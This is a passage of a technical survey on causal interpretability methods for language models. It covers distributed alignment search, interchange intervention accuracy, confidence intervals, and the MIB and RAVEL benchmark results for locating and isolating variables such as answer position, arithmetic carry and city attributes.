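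But DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired output, so it might succeed even where the model has no relevant mechanism. To check this, Arora and colleagues borrowed control tasks from research on probing. A control task pairs the same kinds of input with arbitrary outputs. There is no reason to expect the model to represent such a pairing, so success on it reflects the power of the method. DAS was able to produce these arbitrary pairings too.

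DAS's lead shrank or vanished once Arora and colleagues adjusted for the control task. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the adjusted score was 2.48 for DAS and 3.79 for the probe direction. DAS stayed ahead only in the three smallest models, which had up to 70 million parameters, and by very little in two of them. The unadjusted ranking had partly measured how strongly each method could change the model's output. Arora and colleagues still used DAS to study a 1-billion-parameter model during training, and found that the mechanisms for two difficult constructions appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually.

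### Controls in two studies from 2026

Linguists still use the log odds-ratio, with different controls. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied sentences in which a question word belongs with a later gap, such as "I know what she smiled at", where "what" is the object of "at". This pattern often sounds wrong in English when the gap falls inside one of two verb phrases joined by "and", as in "I know what she hates art and loves". Yet people readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw".

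For every swap, Boguraev and Mahowald trained a control on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped. They subtracted the control's log odds-ratio from the real swap's and averaged the difference over five training runs. Because the control gets the same data and training, the subtraction should largely remove whatever DAS can achieve merely by telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

They trained directions on simple sentences such as "I saw what she got" and then applied them to sentences with joined verb phrases, using three small models, the largest with about half a billion parameters. The directions had more effect on the joined phrases in which the model assigned a higher probability to a gap. Testing a direction on sentences outside its training data is a useful check, because a direction that only exploited the training sentences would be unlikely to track the model's probabilities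 elsewhere.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction learned in one language works in another. They covered 15 languages and three constructions, including subject-verb agreement, in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. One control kept the sentences but scored unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car" and "The men beside the car". Another applied each direction to a construction other than the one it was learned on.

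Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in these controls, and it was stronger between languages with more similar grammar. But the unrelated-word control is easier to beat than the flipped-label one. Boguraev and colleagues tested existing directions on the arbitrary words instead of training new ones, and there's no particular reason why a direction trained to turn "is" into "are" would turn "dog" into "run". So the control shows that the effect is specific to certain words, but it doesn't measure how much of an effect DAS could have produced by training on arbitrary words. The transfer itself is stronger evidence, because the direction was trained without the second language. Boguraev and colleagues also summarised each position by its best layer, whereas CausalGym averages over layers, so the sizes of the scores in the two papers aren't comparable.

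### How far chance can move a score

MIB's 50 public test questions about colours yield 150 pairs. Filtering left Muratore and Mathis with 122 for Gemma-2, so each pair accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the score. They followed MIB in reporting most results from a single training run. At one site they repeated the training three times, and the scores varied by about 0.9 points.

That variation reflects only randomness in training. All three runs used the same test questions, so it doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones. To estimate that, researchers need a confidence interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a procedure for calculating one, which begins by specifying the inputs and interventions over which the score is averaged. Changing the mix of pairs changes the quantity being measured, as the floors already illustrate.

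If the researcher fixes the number of pairs $n$ in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the measured score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any score between 0 and 1. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05.

The formula no longer applies if the researcher looks at the results along the way and stops when they look good. With enough looks, a lucky stretch is likely to turn up. Asiaee therefore adds a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that with 95% probability all contain the true value at once, however often anyone checks. The simplest version replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at the $n$th pair. These smaller allowances add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the total risk of error stays at 5%. Putting numbers into the two formulas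 gives these margins:

| Pairs | Margin if $n$ is fixed in advance | Margin if the researcher may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±19 points | ±35 points |
| 122 | ±12 points | ±24 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.4 points |

A margin of one point with $n$ fixed in advance would take 18,445 pairs. These bounds are cautious, and tighter ones exist. Asiaee notes that an exact binomial interval is also valid for IIA when $n$ is fixed, because each pair either passes or fails. For 45 passes out of 50, this interval runs from about 78% to 97%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 71% to 100%. For researchers who want to check results as they go, Asiaee offers a version that accounts for how much the results vary. In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a result.

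The procedure also allows a researcher to hunt for failures. If they notice that swaps fail on sums above 100, for example, they could draw half of the later pairs from such sums and half from the original mix. A plain average would then be too low, so they weight each result by the pair's probability under the original mix divided by its probability under the new one. Because half of the draws still come from the original mix, no weight can exceed 2. The weighted average still estimates accuracy on the original mix, but in the simplest version the margin of error doubles.

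Even the tighter intervals are too narrow for MIB's colour questions, because the same 50 questions supply all three kinds of pair. One unusual question can affect three results, so the 122 pairs provide less information than 122 independent ones would. Comparing two methods on the same pairs removes some of the noise, since both are tested on the same hard questions. Still, a lead of one or two points on this task amounts to only two or three pairs and could be due to chance. The gap of more than 30 points between DAS and the whole-vector swap for the position in the same task is much less likely to be. Chance is also a smaller concern for the addition task, which has a test set of 1,000 sums.

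### Different algorithms, same score

Testing more pairs of the same kind shrinks the margin but can't remove an ambiguity in the score itself. The algorithm $H$ enters the formula for IIA only through its output after the swap. Muratore and Mathis point out that the score doesn't directly use the algorithm's variables or how it computes them. Any two algorithms that give the same counterfactual labels on the tested pairs therefore get the same IIA at every site.

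They build their method on this observation. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer, instead of a complete algorithm. For the position variable, the list is the four letters in the base question, and the rule is to choose the letter at the source's position. The method reads that position from the model's own answer to the source. With equal training on the colour questions, it scored 90.2% at one site in Gemma-2, against 91.7% for DAS with labels from MIB's algorithm, a gap of about two pairs. The algorithm's steps for finding the right option evidently contribute nothing to the score. The method saves the researcher less work for the carry, since listing the sums with and without it already requires knowing how to add.

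MIB's addition pairs show the effect this ambiguity can have. A site might hold the carry, the tens digit of the answer, or the entire answer. The table gives the label expected under each hypothesis for a pair that flips the carry and for a random pair.

| Base and source | Swap the carry | Swap the answer's tens digit | Swap the entire answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 = 91, source 21 + 60 = 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
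| 17 + 25 = 42, source 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 | 77 |

In the first pair, the source has the same tens digits as the base, and its units digits lead to the same final digit. Only the carry differs, so the source's answer is the same as the counterfactual label. All three hypotheses predict 81, and adding more pairs built this way wouldn't distinguish them. The random pair does distinguish them, because each hypothesis predicts a different answer for it.

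Mueller and colleagues found that the success of swaps in Llama-3.1 depended on which pairs they tested. Swaps at the last token worked in the middle layers on pairs that flip the carry, which suggested that the carry was stored there, but the same swaps failed completely on random pairs. They concluded that the site probably holds the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry.

Averaging the two halves hides this. A site with only the tens digit would pass every pair that flips the carry and a few of the random ones, so it would score a little above 50%. That is double the do-nothing floor and close to DAS's 54% average on Llama-3.1. Subtracting the floor doesn't help, because the site does affect the output, though not in the way the algorithm describes.

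Random pairs solve the problem here because someone had thought of the tens digit as an alternative. No choice of pairs can reveal some other differences between algorithms. One algorithm might find the right option by checking each colour against the question, and another by ruling out the wrong colours. If both then store the position and look up the letter, they give the same label for every swap of the position, and only swaps of their earlier variables could distinguish them. Mueller and colleagues state that their score measures how well one variable matches the model's internal state, not whether the whole algorithm is right.

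## Finding the features that carry the variable

All these scores depend on which part of the hidden vector the researcher swaps. The variable keeps its base value if they swap too little, while swapping too much also copies other information from the source, which can change the answer in ways the algorithm doesn't predict.

Muratore and Mathis measured the second problem at one site, the last token of the colour questions in layer 17 of Gemma-2. They used 44 pairs in which the source and base had different letters and had the right option in different positions. When they copied the whole vector, the model gave the predicted answer (the base's letter at the source's position) on 45.5% of the pairs and the source's own letter on another 13.6%. When they swapped only a 16-dimensional part of the vector found by DAS, these figures were 77.3% and 5.3%. The 5.3% is probably coincidence, because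 the unaltered model gives the source's letter on 6.8% of these pairs.

They also tried sources labelled with letters and bases labelled with the digits 1 to 4. After a whole-vector copy, the model answered with the source's letter on 44% of these pairs, even though the base question had no lettered options.

### Swapping along a direction

A partial swap takes some directions of the vector from the source and leaves the rest of the base vector alone. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden vectors of the base and the source, the new vector is

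$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_s + (I - P)\,h_b.$$

The matrix $P$ is a projection that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace, the space spanned by one or more directions, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The formula swaps the whole vector when $P = I$ and changes nothing when $P = 0$. For a single direction $a$ of length one, $P = aa^{\top}$, and the swap replaces the base vector's component along $a$ with the source vector's. Rodrigues and Kang's test on the puzzle solver removed such a component without replacing it.

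Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden vector has two entries:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The network always answers correctly, but each entry mixes the two inputs.

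Suppose a researcher wants to swap the first input alone. The base is (0, 1), with hidden vector (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 1), with hidden vector (0.60, 1.28). The swap gives the algorithm 1 for both inputs, so it predicts "true". But swapping only the first entry of the hidden vector gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the swap fails.

Changing the first input from 0 to 1 moves the hidden vector by (0.94, 0.34), so that is the direction to swap:

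1. The projection matrix is $P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}$.
2. The source's part along the direction is $P h_s = (0.94, 0.34)$.
3. The base has nothing along it, so $(I - P)h_b$ is still (−0.34, 0.94).
4. The new vector is their sum, (0.60, 1.28). Its entries add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

The whole-vector swap passes this test as well, because the source and the base have the same second input. A second source, (1, 0), tells them apart:

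| Source | Algorithm's prediction | Whole vector | First entry only | Direction (0.94, 0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true | true | false | true |
| (1, 0) | true | false | true | true |

Only the swap along the direction passes both times. In a real model, a variable may be spread over hundreds of entries that also help to store other variables, and nobody knows the direction in advance.

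### Five ways to choose what to swap

Mueller and colleagues compared five methods that all express the hidden vector in some set of coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. The methods differ in where the coordinates come from and how much they use the counterfactual labels.

| Method | Source of the coordinates | Choice of what to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | The vector's own entries | All of them |
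| Mask on plain dimensions | The vector's own entries | Learned from counterfactual labels |
| Mask on principal components | Variation among hidden vectors, without labels | Learned from counterfactual labels |
| Mask on sparse-autoencoder features | A separately trained network, without labels | Learned from counterfactual labels |
| DAS | A rotation learned from counterfactual labels | A fixed number of the rotated axes |

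Unlike the whole-vector swap, a mask requires training. The researcher gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to use, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the counterfactual label more probable. By the end of training, each weight should be close to 0 or 1, and the researcher rounds the weights to get a list of coordinates to swap.

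A mask over plain dimensions can only swap or keep whole entries. The small network has four possible masks, and none of them passes both tests in the table above. Swapping neither entry fails because the answer stays "false", and swapping only the second entry fails when the source is (1, 1). The table shows the failures of the other two masks.

Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the hidden vectors vary along them. They help if the variable lies along directions of large or distinctive variation. If the small network's inputs are independent, and the first equals 1 in 50% of cases and the second in 90%, its principal components are the two directions that separate the inputs. But if all four combinations are equally common, the hidden vectors vary by the same amount in every direction, so the components could be any two perpendicular directions.

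A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's hidden vectors as sums of directions from a large dictionary. Its training allows only a few directions to be active at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers can train it without naming any variable. But the sum only approximates the original vector, so the features may lack some of the information. The directions also generally aren't perpendicular, so swapping a few of them isn't a projection like the one above.

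DAS learns the directions themselves. The researcher chooses a site and a number of directions $k$, and starts from a random orthogonal matrix $R$. The rows of such a matrix are perpendicular axes of length one, so multiplying by $R$ rotates a vector (or reflects it), and multiplying by its transpose undoes the change. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on a base and a source, and store $h_b$ and $h_s$.
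2. Compute $Rh_b$ and $Rh_s$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of $Rh_b$ with those of $Rh_s$.
4. Multiply by $R^{\top}$ to return to the original coordinates, and run the later layers on the result.
5. Compare the model's output probabilities with the counterfactual label, and adjust $R$ to make the label more probable.

The weights of the language model stay fixed throughout. If $p_R$ is the model's output distribution after the swap, the loss to minimise is

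$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

For example, if the label is C, the pair adds about 2.3 to the loss when the altered model gives C a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. After training, the first $k$ rows of $R$ define the subspace for the partial swap.

DAS is far more flexible than a mask. Gemma-2's hidden vector has 2,304 entries, so choosing a mask on plain dimensions involves 2,304 yes-or-no choices. A DAS subspace with 16 directions has 16 × 2,304 = 36,864 numbers to set, and MIB's colour questions provide only 251 training pairs for Gemma-2 after filtering. A good score on the training pairs alone would therefore be weak evidence, so the benchmark tests the swap on new questions.

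### What DAS found in two smaller models

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network with three hidden layers. The network receives four objects and decides whether the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". The obvious algorithm has two variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches.

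In the first layer, with 16 entries in the hidden vector, DAS found subspaces for the two variables with an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of neighbouring entries reached only 60%. These figures are from the best of three training runs, scored on the training data. But when the hypothesis was an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS reached an IIA of about 50% in the same network, which is chance on this task.

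The second test used BERT, trained to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but "the people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "the people are not playing instruments". The algorithm stores whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 100%.

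The researchers then checked whether the subspaces held the relations or only the items being compared. They trained a second rotation inside each subspace to look for a part that held the identity of one item. They found no such part in the equality network, where the IIA was about 51%, but they did find one in BERT, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The supposed record of entailment in BERT was therefore almost entirely a record of the two words. The original test could not separate these possibilities because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

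Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answer the equality task at chance. DAS didn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did once the hidden vector was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take these results as evidence that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise in the large networks is still a reason for caution, because DAS produced it by searching networks that perform no useful computation.

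### Results on the multiple-choice tasks

Mueller and colleagues tested the five methods on the colour questions and the science questions from ARC Easy. Each cell gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Letter" is $O_{\text{Answer}}$ and "position" is $X_{\text{Order}}$.

| Task, model and variable | Whole vector | Mask, plain dimensions | Mask, principal components | Mask, autoencoder features | DAS |
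|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Gemma-2, letter | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Colour, Gemma-2, position | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Colour, Llama-3.1, letter | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Colour, Llama-3.1, position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Colour, Qwen-2.5, letter | 35 (99) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 86 (95) |
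| Colour, Qwen-2.5, position | 49 (99) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 78 (100) |
| Science, Gemma-2, letter | 63 (100) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
| Science, Gemma-2, position | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Science, Llama-3.1, letter | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Science, Llama-3.1, position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |

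DAS has the highest average in every row. Masks on plain dimensions average 3 to 14 points lower in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and the gap is much larger in Qwen-2.5. Over the eight rows for the two larger models, DAS averages 84%, masks on plain dimensions 75%, principal components 66%, autoencoder features 64% and the whole vector 56%.

The whole-vector swap gets its perfect scores for the letter in late layers, where it copies the source's answer. For the position, copying that answer is correct only when the source and base have the same letters in the same order. On the other two kinds of pair, the model gives the source's letter instead of the base's, so this swap would score only about 33% in the last layer.

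Its best scores for the position must therefore come from earlier sites. In Qwen-2.5, copying the whole vector at one of these sites scores 99% without any training. That vector presumably contains the position and little else that the later layers use, so copying all of it does no harm. Muratore and Mathis plotted the scores layer by layer and found that swaps worked best at the option's letter in early layers and at the last token in late ones.

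### DAS as a ceiling

DAS outperforms principal components and autoencoder features partly because of how it is trained. Its loss is a smooth version of the benchmark's score, and its training pairs have the same format and kind of labels as the test pairs. Researchers compute principal components and train autoencoders without specifying a variable. A method that learns from the answers should do better on this test, even if the other features describe the model well.

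DAS is better used as a ceiling, an estimate of the best score a linear subspace could reach at that site. For the position in Gemma-2's science questions, the do-nothing floor is 33% and DAS averages 76%. Masked autoencoder features average 54%, about half of the way from floor to ceiling, and principal components average 64%, nearly three quarters of the way. An unsupervised method that came close to DAS would be impressive, and useful for tasks where nobody has an algorithm to supply the labels.

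The ceiling is only approximate because training can stop at a poor solution. DAS can represent any mask that swaps the same number of entries, but for the letter in Gemma-2's science questions, masks on plain dimensions scored 99% at the best layer, while DAS scored 94%.

The three masks are easier to compare with each other, because they all learn from counterfactual labels and differ only in their coordinates. Autoencoder features score 6 to 14 points lower than plain dimensions in all eight rows where both have a result. This is a poor result for features built to separate concepts. The variable may lie partly in what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or it may be spread over many features, but the scores alone don't show which.

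### Automating the search

With DAS, the researcher must choose the site and the number of directions, and train a new rotation for each combination. Two extensions automate parts of this. Boundless DAS (Wu et al., 2023) learns the size of the subspace along with its directions, and HyperDAS (Sun et al., 2025) uses a second network to choose the token positions. Both still need an algorithm to supply the labels, as Muratore and Mathis point out.

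A method from 2026 narrows down the sites before any rotation is trained. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, compare the effects of swaps in the algorithm with the effects of swaps in the model:

1. Swap each variable in the algorithm on many pairs, and record how the output changes. If the answer goes from D to C, the record is −1 for D and +1 for C.
2. Swap each candidate site in the model on the same pairs, and record the changes in its answer probabilities.
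3. Match variables to sites with similar records.
4. Use separate pairs to decide how many of the matched sites to swap and how strongly.

If swapping a site lowers D by 0.7 and raises C by 0.7, the site closely matches the variable in step 1. The squared distance between their records is 0.18, compared with 2 for a site whose swap has no effect. Step 3 uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving quantities from one set of points to another. Here it moves weight from variables to sites so that the total of weight times squared distance is as small as possible, and a variable can divide its weight among several sites. Chang and colleagues first match variables to whole layers, then repeat the process with smaller parts of the chosen layer.

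They tested this on the colour questions in Gemma-2, using only the last token and averaging over five runs. These scores are for the layer or layers each method selected, unlike MIB's averages.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, plain dimensions | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 |
| Mask, autoencoder features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 |
| Mask, principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |
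| PLOT with principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| DAS at the layers PLOT chose | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |

Using PLOT to choose the layers made DAS about 20 times faster and lowered its accuracy by two points, which is within the variation between runs. On its own, PLOT did no better than the masks on principal components, which took less than a quarter of the time. PLOT's matching also relies on the algorithm's predictions, so it doesn't reduce the supervision a researcher has to provide.

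The table also gives reason to doubt the ranking of the masks. Masks on plain dimensions score 66.1% for the letter here, although their best layer reached 99% in MIB. In the run for which Chang and colleagues give details, the mask swapped 1,142 of the 2,304 entries. A mask that could take nearly every entry in a late layer would behave like a whole-vector swap and get the letter right, which might explain the difference. On average in this table, autoencoder features score slightly higher than plain dimensions but much lower than principal components.

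MIB's public leaderboard has attracted few other methods. The organisers of BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* posted its results there, under the competition's rules. Arad and colleagues report substantial improvements from the only team in this track, whose methods used non-linear functions or small neural networks during training. Muratore and Mathis used only linear maps because a successful swap proves less when the map is non-linear.

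### Taking the labels from the model

Muratore and Mathis train a subspace much as DAS does, but their targets are the model's own answer probabilities. The researcher lists the possible answers instead of writing an algorithm. In an example for the position variable, the option letters are X, C, P and A, and the model gives a probability of 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the others. Scaled to add up to 1, these probabilities become 0.06, 0.82, 0.06 and 0.06.

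When this question is the source, the altered model should give those same four shares to the base's letters, whatever the letters are. If $q_i(s)$ is the share of the $i$th option in the source and $q_i(b \leftarrow s)$ its share in the base after the swap, training minimises

$$\sum_i q_i(s)\,\log\frac{q_i(s)}{q_i(b \leftarrow s)}.$$

This is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. It doesn't involve the right answer, so the researcher can pair questions at random.

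Muratore and Mathis's method beat the published DAS scores, averaged over layers, in six of the ten rows of MIB's multiple-choice results. But they note that the published DAS runs used fewer training steps and only the benchmark's own pairs. When they gave both methods equal training at one site in Gemma-2, DAS scored 91.7% for the position and their method scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how it treated probability outside the four letters. On RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, their method did worse than DAS.

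At the same site, they tested how much MIB's carefully constructed pairs contribute to training. These scores all use the model's own probabilities as the target:

| Training pairs | IIA |
|---|---|
| MIB's pairs, with 108 different base questions | 89.9% |
| The same bases and sources, randomly re-paired | 89.9% |
| Both bases and sources drawn from the 108 base questions | 84.2% |
| Both drawn from all 383 questions the model answers correctly | 90.8% |

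Re-pairing the questions made almost no difference, but limiting the sources to the 108 base questions lowered the score by more than five points. Training on MIB's pairs with the right answers as labels reached 91.4%. So MIB's dataset seems to help mainly by supplying a larger variety of sources. This applies to training, not to the choice of test pairs, and only to one variable at one site.

Training can also include questions that the model gets wrong. Labelling these with the correct answer trains the swap to transfer a position that the source's hidden vector presumably doesn't encode. Training then favours directions that contain information about the correct answer over those that determine the model's choice.

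Muratore and Mathis tested this on ARC science questions, training on all 2,241 questions whether or not Gemma-2 had answered them correctly. The earlier comparison on wrongly answered source questions comes from this experiment, and two intermediate training targets help to explain the gap:

| Training target | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 72.1% |
| The model's top answer, treated as certain | 79.3% |
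| The model's top answer, with its actual probability | 84.7% |
| The model's probabilities for all four options | 85.9% |

About half of the gain comes from using the model's answer instead of the right one, and most of the rest comes from keeping the model's confidence in that answer. Even on questions it answered correctly, Gemma-2 gave its top option an average probability of only 0.78, so a label that treats the answer as certain misrepresents the model's state. The exact split is uncertain because there were only 111 of these pairs and the scores for right-answer labels varied by about 5.6 points between training runs.

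The researchers also trained a small controller that writes a position into the subspace without a source question. The model then chose the requested option 94.8% of the time. With the same controller, the rate was 81.7% in a DAS subspace and 83.9% in a subspace made of principal components, but neither of those subspaces was trained together with the controller. DAS did better than principal components in swaps, but not in this kind of control.

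They then changed the labels on the options without retraining the swaps. Every learned subspace, including the one from DAS, scored 100% when both questions used lowercase letters. Swaps from a source with digits into a base with capital letters also produced the correct position on 92% to 96% of pairs. The subspaces therefore encode the position in a form that doesn't depend on how the source labels its options.

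The reverse swap was much less successful. When the base question used digits, the model followed the source's position on only 45% to 49% of pairs, although it answered 95% of such questions correctly without a swap. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model doesn't rely on this subspace alone when it answers with digits.

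## Separating variables stored in the same vector

Replacing a hidden vector can produce the intended answer but also change variables that were meant to stay fixed. Suppose a language model is given "Paris is in the continent of", and a researcher replaces its hidden vector at "Paris" with the vector at "Tokyo" from the sentence "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes from Europe to Asia, the vector evidently carries the continent. But it presumably also carries everything else the model has retrieved about Tokyo, so the same replacement would also change the model's answers about Paris's country to Japan and its language to Japanese.

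Isolation is the requirement that swapping one variable leaves the others as they were. To test it, the researcher has to make the same swap while the model answers questions about other attributes of Paris:

| Question about Paris | No swap | Everything about Tokyo swapped in | Only the continent swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Country | France | Japan | France |
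| Language | French | Japanese | French |

### How RAVEL scores isolation

The example comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark from which MIB took its questions about cities. *RAVEL* is much larger than MIB's version, covering 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. For example, a city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and a verb has a definition, pronunciation, past tense and third-person singular.

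The base input is always a prompt for an attribute, written either as a sentence or as an unfinished data record with the city filled in and the continent left blank. The source input can be the same kind of prompt or a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions the entity.

Let $A$ be the attribute to swap and $F$ the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds it. Write $b_A$ for a base prompt that asks about $A$, and $A_b$ and $A_s$ for the attribute's values for the base and source entities. The first score is the share of swaps that change the attribute as intended:

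$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[N_{F \leftarrow s}(b_A) = A_s\big].$$

The second makes the same swap while the prompt asks about some other attribute $B$, and counts how often the answer stays right for the base. If the entity has $k$ attributes, it averages over the other $k-1$:

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[N_{F \leftarrow s}(b_B) = B_b\big].$$

Huang and colleagues average the Cause and Iso scores into a combined score called Disentangle. In the table above, swapping everything gets 100% for Cause and 0% for Iso, and swapping nothing gets the reverse, so both average 50%. Only the last column averages 100%.

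DAS learns its subspace from pairs whose answer should change, so nothing in its original training discourages it from copying the country along with the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version that also trains on pairs whose answer should stay the same. For the continent, one pair might ask for the continent of Paris, with Asia as the label, and another might ask what people in Paris speak, with French as the label. The loss adds the two aims together:

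$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(B).$$

Each term is the usual penalty for giving the label a low probability. Masks have a multi-task version too.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Huang and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a model from 2023. They kept entities and prompts on which it was usually right (97.1% of the time for cities) and swapped vectors at the last token of the entity's name. One test used entities that were absent from training, and the other used familiar entities in new prompts. These are the combined scores, averaged over the five types of entity:

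| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask on plain dimensions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Leaving the model unchanged would score about 50%, though the table has no row for this, so the first four methods were no better than doing nothing, or barely better. Scores can fall below 50% because a swap can destroy the right answer without producing the source's answer. The principal components and autoencoder features also had a disadvantage that they don't have in MIB, because the ones to swap were selected using a linear probe, without measuring the effects of swapping them.

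The separate scores show what multi-task training gained and what it gave up. For cities that were absent from training:

| Attribute swapped | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

Ordinary DAS usually changed the country as intended, but it disturbed the other attributes 70% of the time. The multi-task version mostly left them unchanged but changed the country less often. In the test with new prompts, swapping its language subspace changed the language only 20% of the time and preserved the other attributes 90.3% of the time. The combined score of 55% therefore mostly reflects attributes that stayed the same, because the swap had little effect.

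Isolation also required later layers than transfer. From layer 8, multi-task DAS could find a subspace that changed the country fairly reliably, but its Iso score at that layer was only about 0.5. The Iso score reached 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked.

Researchers still use RAVEL in this form. *AbsTopK* (2025) evaluates sparse autoencoders by the average of the two scores, and it also uses probes to choose the features. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to Llama-3.1 to separate a city's language from its five other attributes. It samples five pairs about the language for every pair about the other attributes, so it weights the two aims differently than Huang and colleagues did. Because the aims compete, a different weighting can produce a different subspace for the same variable in the same model.

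### RAVEL inside MIB

Mueller and colleagues kept only cities and three of their attributes: country, continent and language. Their causal model looks up all three for the city, determines which one the prompt is about, and outputs it. Half of the sources are about a different attribute from the base, such as "People in Tokyo speak" for a base about the continent. The other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city.

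MIB reports a single IIA instead of two scores. Half of the base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so the IIA works like the combined score in the original, and a swap that has no effect again gets about 50% or somewhat more.

The whole-vector swap scores near 50% for different reasons at different sites. At the city's name, it replaces one city with another, so it passes the first half and fails most of the second. At the last token of the prompt, it has little effect in early layers, before the model has gathered the answer there. In late layers it copies the source's next word, so a question about the continent of Paris might get the answer "Japanese", which is wrong whichever attribute the researcher meant to swap.

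These are the averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask, plain dimensions | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask, principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
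| Mask, autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that methods can locate and separate the attributes holds for DAS, but much less for the other methods. Masks on principal components and on autoencoder features have average scores within a few points of those for the random subspaces that Muratore and Mathis swapped (about 61% for the continent, 50% for the country and 55% for the language), and sometimes below them. Masks on plain dimensions do somewhat better, except for the language in Gemma-2.

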